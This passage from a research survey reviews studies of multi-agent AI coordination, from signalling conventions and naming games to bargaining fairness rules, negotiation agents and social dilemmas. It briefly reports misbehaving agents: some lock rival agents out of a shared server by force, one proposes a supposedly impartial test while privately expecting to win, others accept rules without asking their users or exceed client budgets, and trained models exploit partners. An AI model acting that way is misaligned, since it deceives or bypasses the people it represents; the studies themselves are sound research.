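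Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then adopted a code in which a lit lamp means a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed dog. Neither seems to have seriously considered that the other might find the opposite code natural.

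Gemini used its code consistently, so it could at least coordinate with a copy of itself. Other models could not. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical instance, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It acted as though it and its copy shared a code, but it had no stable code. It turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it had seen.

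Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the best strategy when they knew nothing about their partner. More capable models did not reliably do better. More reasoning made the newer Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Models that reason for longer may convince themselves that a shared convention exists when it doesn't, which Hayler and colleagues saw in some of the smaller models.

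The shared background helped in some games. When models wrote programs to play a game with cards A and C and actions 1 and 2, they nearly always paired A with 1 and C with 2. Older algorithms, which can't use the labels, choose a safe option that scores lower. But in a version where the opposite pairing scored higher, some programs switched to it while others kept the alphabetical pairing, and the scores fell.

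A lever game produced the same conflict. One lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either choice would be fine if both players made it. Alphabetical order is also fragile as a convention, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

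Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short set of written principles instructing them to avoid any strategy that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signalling code that the players could swap for an equivalent one. This is close to other-play in plain English. With these instructions, agents in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall, and failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The instructions helped much less when models wrote programs. In games that allowed time to develop a convention, the instructions also made agents too cautious, so they kept taking the safe option. A shorter set of principles, which a language model developed by trial and error, worked better for Grok but brought only modest gains for other models.

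Some evidence from Hanabi is more encouraging. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent in teams of o4-mini agents. All-Grok teams averaged 14.9 points and all-o4-mini teams 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The scores of the 2020 self-play agents had collapsed when they played with unfamiliar partners, but these models' scores did not.

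This may be because the language models relied on fewer private codes. Their scores were far below the 24 points that specialised agents reach with their training partners, and cautious, literal play is easier for a stranger to follow. Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models this way and call the evidence preliminary. Hayler and colleagues did find failures caused by a convention in a smaller version of Hanabi. Players who used the "Good Touch Principle", a rule popular with human enthusiasts, assumed they should eventually play every card they got a hint about, but their partner was not following that rule when giving hints.

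### Conventions without a leader

Agents that meet repeatedly don't have to guess right the first time, because they can remember what happened and adjust. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with the naming game, which researchers had already used in experiments with people.

In the main version, 24 copies of one language model choose among ten letters. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each names a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent then records both choices and the result in a memory that holds its last five interactions. The agents' instructions don't mention a wider population or ask for a common letter.

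At first the agents mostly fail to match. An agent that succeeds nearly always repeats its letter, while one that fails tends to switch to its partner's. A few letters become more common, and eventually all the agents use the same one. Agents running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round (each agent gets a couple of turns per round on average), while those running the fourth model, the older Llama 2, took longer. Llama 3 agents reached agreement even in a population of 200. The agents didn't need good will to agree, since the researchers told them to maximise their own points and some even accepted a loss to hurt their partner.

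When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, Llama 3 populations always settled on A. Individual agents already preferred A, so it was an ordinary focal point. More surprisingly, when the only choices were Q and M, all 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M, even though agents with empty memories chose each letter about half the time.

The bias came from how agents responded to their history. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, and failing both times, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85% of the time on its third turn. After the same history with M and Q swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q just as often, but the Llama agent chose it only 45% of the time. Agents with empty memories did not show this difference. Over many interactions, the difference was enough to decide the outcome for the whole population.

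Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a population holds to a convention. They started with every agent agreeing on one letter, then introduced committed agents that always played the other. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to make the rest switch.

| Model | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
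|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The required share of committed agents ranged from 2% to 67%, so in some cases they had to be a majority. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, but these results give no reason to expect a single threshold for language models. The Claude result is weaker evidence of collective bias than the others, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve.

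These models are now old, and each population consisted of copies of a single model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the work to other models and to pairs of meaningful words. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate large populations with little compute. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where there had been none. For instance, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

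The direction also depended on the model. Given the words "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi favoured "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his", although individual agents of all four had nearly the same initial preference. Larger populations were more predictable, and above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, every simulation that reached agreement ended with the same word. The mathematics of how majorities spread explains some of this. Tests of single agents would not have revealed which word each model's populations would settle on.

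### Eighty agents and one game

Agreeing on a letter is much simpler than agreeing on how to build something together. Anthropic tested the harder task in experiments it published in August 2026, asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Every agent in a group ran on the same model and had its own virtual machine. Each group shared a forum and a code repository and worked for 12 hours. Anthropic compared five models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

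The researchers counted how many pull requests (proposals to change the main version of the code) the agents merged. They also measured code sharing, which is how much of the files an agent worked on had been written by others. Code sharing is zero if every agent works only on its own files.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but rarely combined their work. In groups of 80, the Sonnet agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus agents opened 980, and both closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned the conflicting changes. For these two models, the share of pull requests that were merged also fell steeply as groups grew.

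Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but their agents hardly touched each other's files. This resembles pulling the 0.9 lever, because "leave other agents' files alone" is an easy convention that prevents conflicts but gives up whatever the agents could have gained by improving each other's code. Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, was the only one that merged most of its work while sharing a relatively large amount of code, though every model shared fairly little.

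Anthropic also tried different ways of organising the groups. Some agents were told only to form teams and work together. Others were told which types of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction or play testing. In a third version, one agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the rest. These arrangements made little difference, and the games were bad in all of them. The arrangements may have mattered little because an agent with an assigned role knows what to work on but not how to fit its changes together with another agent's. The poor games are weaker evidence about coordination, since Anthropic says its models have poor taste in game design anyway.

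Real agents can talk to each other, which would solve the lever game at once. In a large project, though, agents have to notice that they need an agreement before they can discuss one, and then they have to keep to it. The agents building games had a forum from the start, but those running on the older models still produced hundreds of changes that they could not combine.

### A shared upbringing or a set of dialects

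Developmental training would make these problems easier if all agents learned the same conventions during it, which depends on how much of that training they shared. The Hanabi agents of 2020 learned the same game by the same method, and those with identical networks differed only in their random starting points. They still developed conventions that agents trained separately could not interpret. If each developer trained its own cohort of agents together, each cohort might develop different conventions.

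The naming-game results suggest that these dialects would tend to depend on the underlying model. Large populations of one model usually settled on the same word, so two cohorts built on that model but trained separately might end up with matching conventions. Cohorts built on different models might not, even with the same curriculum. This extrapolates far from choices between two words, and none of these studies brought together two populations with different conventions.

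Developers could also write conventions into the training text, as Aydin and colleagues would do with values. If several developers used the same text, their agents would all learn the same rules. This should work well in situations that the writers foresee, but less well in new ones, where agents have to extend what they learned. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 disagreed about the light even though they were presumably trained on many of the same books and websites.

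Agents trained identically would also struggle, as copies do, when they need to do different things. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video in which two Waymo self-driving cars fail to coordinate. If two cars with the same software meet in a tunnel with room for only one, both may wait or both may go. They need some difference between them, such as which arrived first, to decide which one gives way.

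Good training would therefore have to teach agents to recognise when they share no convention with a partner, and to choose an option that works anyway. It would also have to teach them to notice and adopt local conventions. These abilities can conflict. The written principles, for example, made agents too cautious to develop a convention together. A stubborn minority can also easily sway agents that adapt readily, so a developer whose agents never changed their choices could end up setting the convention for everyone. This would hardly matter if the convention were which side of the road to drive on, but it would matter a good deal if it determined how agents with different ideas of fairness divided a gain.

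## Bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness

In a bargaining problem, two agents can both gain from a deal, but several deals are possible and their principals prefer different ones. The agents need to settle on the same deal, much as drivers need to use the same side of the road, except that drivers don't usually mind which side it is.

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives the standard description of bargaining between two parties. Each feasible outcome gives the parties payoffs u₁ and u₂. If they fail to agree, they get d₁ and d₂, called the disagreement point, so the first party gains u₁ − d₁ from a deal and the second gains u₂ − d₂. A bargaining rule takes the feasible outcomes and the disagreement point and selects one outcome.

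The utilitarian rule selects the outcome with the largest total payoff. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. Nash's rule selects the outcome with the largest product of gains, which favours outcomes that are valuable overall but not too lopsided. Suppose contract A gives the two agents payoffs of 10 and 2, contract B gives them 5 each, and no deal gives them both 0. The utilitarian rule selects A, while the egalitarian rule and Nash's rule select B.

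| Rule | Quantity to maximise | Contract A | Contract B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | u₁ + u₂ | 12 | 10 | A |
| Egalitarian | min(u₁ − d₁, u₂ − d₂) | 2 | 5 | B |
| Nash | (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) | 20 | 25 | B |

One developer might train its agent to follow the utilitarian rule while another trains its agent to follow the egalitarian rule. If each agent insists on the contract its rule favors, they sign neither and both principals get 0, although either contract would have been better for both. This can happen even if neither agent is selfish. The egalitarian agent might represent the first principal and hold out for B, while the utilitarian agent represents the second and holds out for A. Both agents would then be holding out for the contract that is worse for their own principal.

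### Why the agents can't just use the correct rule

Nash defended his rule with four axioms. A rule should never select an outcome if another would make one party better off and neither worse off, a property called Pareto optimality. It should treat the parties alike if their positions are interchangeable. Its choice should not depend on the units or zero point used to measure a party's payoffs. And if an outcome the rule did not select becomes unavailable, the choice should stay the same. Nash proved that only his rule satisfies all four.

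The proof assumes that the parties can also agree to a lottery. With lotteries, Nash's rule in the example selects a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B, instead of B alone. The expected payoffs are about 6.7 and 4, and their product is about 26.7. The utilitarian rule still selects A and the egalitarian rule still selects B, so all three rules give different answers.

The axiom about units matters because there is no common scale for what two clients want. Suppose the second party had used numbers five times as large for the same preferences, so that contract A was worth (10, 10) and contract B was worth (5, 25). The utilitarian rule would switch to B and the egalitarian rule would switch to A, even though the contracts were the same. Without lotteries, Nash's rule would still select B, by 125 to 100. A utilitarian can reply that people do compare one another's gains, at least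 roughly, and that a rule that ignores who needs the money more leaves out something important.

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) also notes, in favour of Nash's rule, that rational agents who take turns making offers end up close to the outcome it selects. This is a prediction about bargaining power and doesn't make the outcome fair. Nash's rule can also leave one party worse off when the available payoffs increase, which the egalitarian rule avoids.

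The parties can also argue about the disagreement point. If the first party had another offer worth 4, it would gain only 1 from contract B. The egalitarian and Nash rules would then both select A, which has the higher minimum gain (2 against 1) and the higher product of gains (12 against 5). An agent therefore has a reason to look for a good alternative before it negotiates, or to pretend that it has one.

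### Agents trained apart on different rules

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argued that research on cooperation between learning agents had mostly missed this problem. Researchers usually tested agents in games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have only one obvious way to cooperate. Agents that learn to cooperate in those games may still fail in games with several ways to cooperate, each favouring a different side. The paper calls it normative disagreement when developers have independently trained agents on incompatible principles for choosing between these ways to cooperate.

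Some bargaining problems have an easy solution. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If the payoffs are (3, 2) for Bach, (2, 3) for Stravinsky and (0, 0) for going separately, they can toss a coin, and any rule that treats them alike allows this. But if the payoffs are (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, the utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky and Nash's rule selects the coin toss.

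Fairness rules still help exclude unreasonable demands. If the options gave payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would select the second, so an agent that insisted on it could not claim to be following a different idea of fairness. In the concert game with unequal payoffs, however, both choices can reasonably be defended as fair.

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of reinforcement-learning agents in four games. Two were social dilemmas with a single cooperative outcome: a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. The other two, a repeated version of the unequal concert game and a modified coin game, were bargaining problems. Some agents learned by a method called LOLA, which accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. Others learned a form of tit-for-tat, with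 one policy for cooperating according to a chosen fairness rule and another for punishing a partner that stopped cooperating.

The scoring was generous. For each fairness rule w in the experiment, the researchers calculated how far a pair had got from failure towards the best result by that rule:

(w(result) − w(failure)) / (w(best) − w(failure)).

They then took the highest of these scores, so a pair got full marks if its result was ideal by any of the rules.

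In the two social dilemmas, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same fairness rule and sharply when they followed different ones. The LOLA agents had no explicit fairness rule, but in the concert game, separate runs still settled on different outcomes and agents from different runs often failed to cooperate, so developers can produce normative disagreement by accident.

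In the modified coin game, disagreement about fairness can lead to conflict. The players earn the most in total if they always take certain coins together, but one player benefits more from this than the other. A rule that also takes inequality into account lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin alone. The tit-for-tat agents classified some moves that followed a different impartial rule from their own as defection and punished them.

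### Accepting more than one rule

To fix this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. An agent starts with one rule and picks again from its set if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes its partner only after checking for this kind of disagreement. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. Scores in the modified coin game also improved, and having even one flexible agent helped in both games.

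However, a partner can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts either contract in the earlier example will end up with B whenever its partner insists on B. The developers of the two agents then face the following choice, assuming that two flexible agents toss a coin.

| | Second agent insists on B | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent insists on A** | 0, 0 | 10, 2 |
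| **First agent accepts either** | 5, 5 | 7.5, 3.5 |

Each developer does best to train an agent that insists on its own standard of fairness if the other developer's agent is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's insists. The developers therefore already face the original bargaining problem when they decide how to train their agents.

Better engineering would not remove this trade-off. Suppose the first agent's strategy comes from an equilibrium that leads to A, and the second's from one that leads to B. The first agent can't get more than 5 against this partner, because if it could, it would have had a reason to abandon the B equilibrium. For the same reason, the second agent can't get more than 2. So at best they get (5, 2), which is no better for either party than signing A or B. An agent that reliably does better against such partners must be using a strategy that others can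 exploit. Stastny and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agents can communicate.

If the agent accepts only impartial rules, a stubborn partner can exploit it only as far as the least favourable of those rules, such as B in the example, and can't push it to (1, 11) in the earlier case. Developmental training could aim for something like this by teaching an agent several defensible ideas of fairness and how they differ from greed, but the agent's principal would sometimes get 5 when a tougher agent would have got 10.

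This defence depends on knowing what each outcome is worth to the other side. The agents in these experiments knew their partners' rewards exactly, but a real negotiator can lie about its client's needs to make the contract it wants look like the fair one. The designers also wrote the list of rules and the switching procedure by hand, although they suggested that future agents might themselves discuss the principles.

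### What language models treat as fair

Language models can hold that discussion, but no developer gives them a single formula for fairness. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) summarises earlier research on what shapes fairness in their bargaining. One study traced it to pretraining. Another found that fine-tuning negotiators to maximise their own reward destroyed the balance between the two sides, and a third found that a well-designed curriculum could nearly restore it. The curriculum result is encouraging for developmental training. However, the paper concludes that training can't reliably produce fair behaviour, which supports the case for the separate enforcement mechanism it proposes and tries to build.

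Models sometimes default to equal splits. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents shared resources that they needed for different projects. Both agents asked for the same amount of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. An equal split is an easy focal point that needs no explanation, but it wastes value if one project needs mostly steel and the other mostly timber. The agents could have learned about such differences by asking each other what they were building.

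Deals that are both efficient and fair seem to be rare. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks and scaled the payoffs so that the two sides' total could be at most 1. A deal counted as efficient if the total came within about 0.05 of that maximum, and as both efficient and fair if the product of the payoffs was also at least 0.20. A split of 72 to 28 would barely pass. Claude's deals were efficient 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's 14.5%, but for both models only 8% to 9% were also fair.

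Instructions affect how often agents agree. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), driving agents bargained with each other in 1,080 trials and reached agreement in 750. Agreement was generally more common when the researchers gave agents fairness-oriented goals than when both agents had aggressive ones.

Agents agreed less often when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense. This is surprising, because an equal split ought to be the obvious answer. Perhaps aggressive agents weren't looking for an equal split, and unequal traffic gave one side a good argument for taking more. *Sharing the Road* (2026) also reports that mutual concessions helped agents agree but could leave some road space unused. When only one side had a fairness goal, the agreement rate differed by 29 percentage points depending on which side had it.

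### Negotiating for people

An agent's negotiating skill may matter more to ordinary customers than whether it follows the Nash or the utilitarian standard of fairness. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

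The stronger models generally got better terms. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 purchases that all the relevant pairs had completed. Weaker buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more than it paid when it bought from itself. Weaker sellers facing it received 7% to 14% less than it received when it sold to itself. The average price was over $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect expensive items. The sellers' profits would have fallen by a larger percentage than their revenue, because their costs stayed the same.

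The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

Closing many deals was not a sign of skill. GPT-3.5 closed many at thin margins, while GPT-4o-mini had the highest margins but closed few. GPT-4.1 balanced margins with the number of deals and made 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 models, also found that models can reach agreement often and still get poor value.

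Sometimes agents should not reach a deal. Zhu and colleagues gave some buyers a budget below the seller's cost, so a sale would require one side to break its instructions. Overall, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its client's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the better models stayed below 3%. Weaker models acting as buyers also tended to keep asking for a discount after the seller had named its final price, until they ran out of rounds.

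When their budget covered the retail price, buyers tended to accept the first price within it. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some buyers told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price.

These models are old, and the money was imaginary. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded on Slack for a week without consulting their owners. The company ran four versions of the market at once. Two used Opus 4.5 for everyone, and the other two gave each person a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus version were carried out. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people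 brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than haggling better.

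The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, which makes customer complaints a poor safeguard against bad agents. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

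Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, after accounting for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. But this was a friendly market among colleagues who had volunteered, and every agent was a Claude model, so aggressive instructions might matter more between companies.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, found that the agents' capability determined how much of the possible gain they realised and how reliably they avoided contracts worse than no deal. A good negotiator can therefore help both sides as well as gain more for its own side.

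Current models often fail to use accurate information about the other side's preferences when they bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that received information about their partner's preferences modelled those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better terms. They conceded on what the partner cared about without asking for enough in return. Opening offers influenced the final deals more than the parties' preferences did.

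In a market with many sellers, an agent may not bargain much. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents looking for restaurants and contractors on behalf of customers, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the customers' agents received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which won between 60% and 100% of the time, while third offers hardly ever won. Businesses in such a market would do better to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

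Customers' total benefit also fell when the number of search results rose from three to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the longer lists of results included more unsuitable businesses, and that the agents then accepted early offers from them.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents that calculated their best strategy. People made concessions out of fairness, the calculating agents rejected many offers, and the language models accepted most of them. This suggests that language models are more likely to accept a bad deal than to hold out for a principle. Accepting so readily prevents the deadlock between the utilitarian and the egalitarian, but it lets whoever makes the first offer set the terms.

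### Three agents and one server

Agents seem much less willing to compromise when doing so would mean failing at their task. In the conflict over the server, the three copies had incompatible instructions, so no deal could satisfy all three users. Anthropic sorted each model's 120 runs by how they ended.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part |
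| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going after four hours |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, and only two or three runs ended any other way. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each left dozens of conflicts unresolved, while runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the agents agreed on a truce only after one of them had won by force and then reversed what it had done. Greater capability helped agents reach a settlement, but it also helped them lock other agents out quickly. Anthropic therefore treats the ability to make peace as separate from other abilities.

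The agents could reach truces once they worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of the successful runs, they left written apologies where the others would find them, removed the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that reaching a truce requires both the ability to think about how other agents will react and the judgement to stop when instructions lead to a conflict. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. Anthropic's explanation is a plausible reading of the transcripts, but the experiment didn't vary the two abilities separately.

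The driving agents in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* showed a similar pattern. Constructive give-and-take occurred in 49.5% of the trials that ended in agreement and 19.7% of those that broke down. Escalation occurred in every breakdown but in only 2.7% of agreements. Harsh words alone did not prevent a deal, and in the successful trials agents often lowered their bids after the other side pushed them. The direction of cause is uncertain, since agents already close to a deal have less reason to escalate.

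The situation also made a truce easier to reach. The disagreement point was bad for everyone, because no user wants a server that three programs are fighting over. The agents' positions were nearly identical, so standing down and asking a human treated them equally, much as a coin toss would treat the two friends. All three also ran on the same model, so they probably had similar ideas about what was fair. The 98% figure is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 can stop fighting with copies of itself, but little evidence about agents with different standards of fairness, the case in which separately trained agents failed in the 2021 experiments.

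The speed tournaments that some Mythos 5 agents held came closer to a real bargain over rules. But the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed an objective test partly because it expected to win, and it reminded itself not to appear to be picking a measure that suited it. Its proposal was impartial in form, like the utilitarian rule when proposed by a party that would get 10 under it. The other two agents accepted the proposal without asking their users, who might have cared about something other than speed.

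## Cooperation in social dilemmas, and collusion against outsiders

Agents can harm their principals just by each doing its job, even when they don't disagree about anything. Suppose ten agents work for ten different principals. Each agent can take an action, such as flooding a shared server with requests, that gives its own principal a benefit of 1 but does 0.2 of harm to each of the ten principals, including its own. The action brings the agent's principal a net gain of 0.8, whatever the other agents do. But if all ten agents take it, each principal ends up with 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, compared with 0 if none had.

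Researchers call this a social dilemma, a situation where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known two-player case, loyalty to one's own principal is enough to produce the loss. An agent that holds back alone doesn't help its principal either. That principal ends up at −1.8, while the other nine agents' principals end up at −0.8.

Enough concern for the other principals would prevent the loss. If an agent gives each of them a fraction w of the weight it gives its own, the action is worth 0.8 − 9 × 0.2w, which is negative once w exceeds about 44%. With a hundred principals and the same loss to each, w would only have to exceed about 4%, because the action would harm 99 others instead of nine. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues name shared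 codebases, public databases and computing power as resources that agents could ruin in this way.

### Repetition and reputation

Selfish agents can also have a reason to hold back if they will meet again. Let g be what an agent gains in one round by defecting, and L what it loses in each later round because the others stop cooperating. If the probability of another round is always δ, the agent can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds, so cooperation pays if

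g ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ).

In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, a defector gains 5 − 3 = 2 now and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round, so δ must be at least one half. In the ten-agent case, g is 0.8 and L is 1, so δ must be at least four ninths.

This calculation assumes that the others never forgive, so a single mistake would end cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It did very well in political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. It suits pairs better than groups, because retaliation in a group also hurts those who cooperated. If one of the ten agents floods the server and the others flood it in return, they punish every principal, including those whose agents behaved well. Repeating the game doesn't guarantee cooperation, because no agent can gain by cooperating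 alone if the others always defect.

Agents in a large society may rarely meet the same partner twice, but they can still cooperate through indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. Suppose the helper gives up c, the recipient gains b, and the helper knows the recipient's record with probability q. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains that a rule of helping only those with a good record can withstand free riders if qb > c. The rule can still fail if too many agents help everyone, because free riders then do well again. More robust rules let an agent refuse to help a free rider without damaging its own record.

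### Learning with a learning partner

Agents trained by reinforcement learning often miss these opportunities. Two agents that each adjust their own behaviour to earn more reward usually end up defecting, even when they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, attributed this to each agent treating the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. They proposed LOLA, the method that some of the agents used in Stastny and colleagues' bargaining games.

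Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable settings of agents 1 and 2, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) the total reward that agent 1 can expect. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁. A LOLA learner also predicts the change Δθ₂ that agent 2 is about to make in pursuit of its own reward, and tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small changes this is roughly

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The slope ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much a change in agent 2's behaviour matters to agent 1. Agent 1 can influence Δθ₂, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 treats it. Agent 1 therefore learns to act in ways that lead agent 2 to benefit it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means rewarding cooperation and punishing defection.

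In Foerster and colleagues' game, each player got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round and LOLA learners −1.06. The LOLA learners' play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary learners. When a LOLA learner was paired with an ordinary one, the LOLA learner got −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, but the LOLA learner gained more.

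The basic version of LOLA could read its partner's parameters, which another developer would be unlikely to allow. When both agents had this access in the coin game, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is inconsistent, because each agent assumes that the other is an ordinary learner even when the other is using LOLA too.

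Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas made models from several families greedy. A later relative of LOLA called Advantage Alignment taught them to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which for two agents amounts to

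A₁* = A₁ + k × P₁ × A₂.

Here A₁ is how much better the current choice is for agent 1 than its usual behaviour, and A₂ is the same for agent 2. P₁ adds up the earlier values of A₁, with older ones counting for less, and k is a positive constant. Training reinforces choices with a high A₁*. If things have gone well for agent 1 so far, P₁ is positive and training favours choices that help its partner. If they have gone badly, training favours choices that hurt its partner.

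The ability to influence a partner's learning also makes exploitation easier. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models trained to do this exploited their partners in every game tested. Partners that began by defecting were still exploited, but this took longer because the models first had to lure them by cooperating.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate without any special formula if their training partners vary enough. Small agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits. They had to work out what kind of partner they faced from its moves. Pairs of learning agents trained this way came to cooperate, while pairs that trained only with each other, or that knew from the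 start whom they faced, ended up defecting.

Agents that met many kinds of partner learned to adapt quickly, which made them easy to exploit. When Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned to exploit others this way trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate until both did. This supports training agents with varied partners, at least in one simple game, but the agents cooperated because each could put pressure on the other.

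### What language models do

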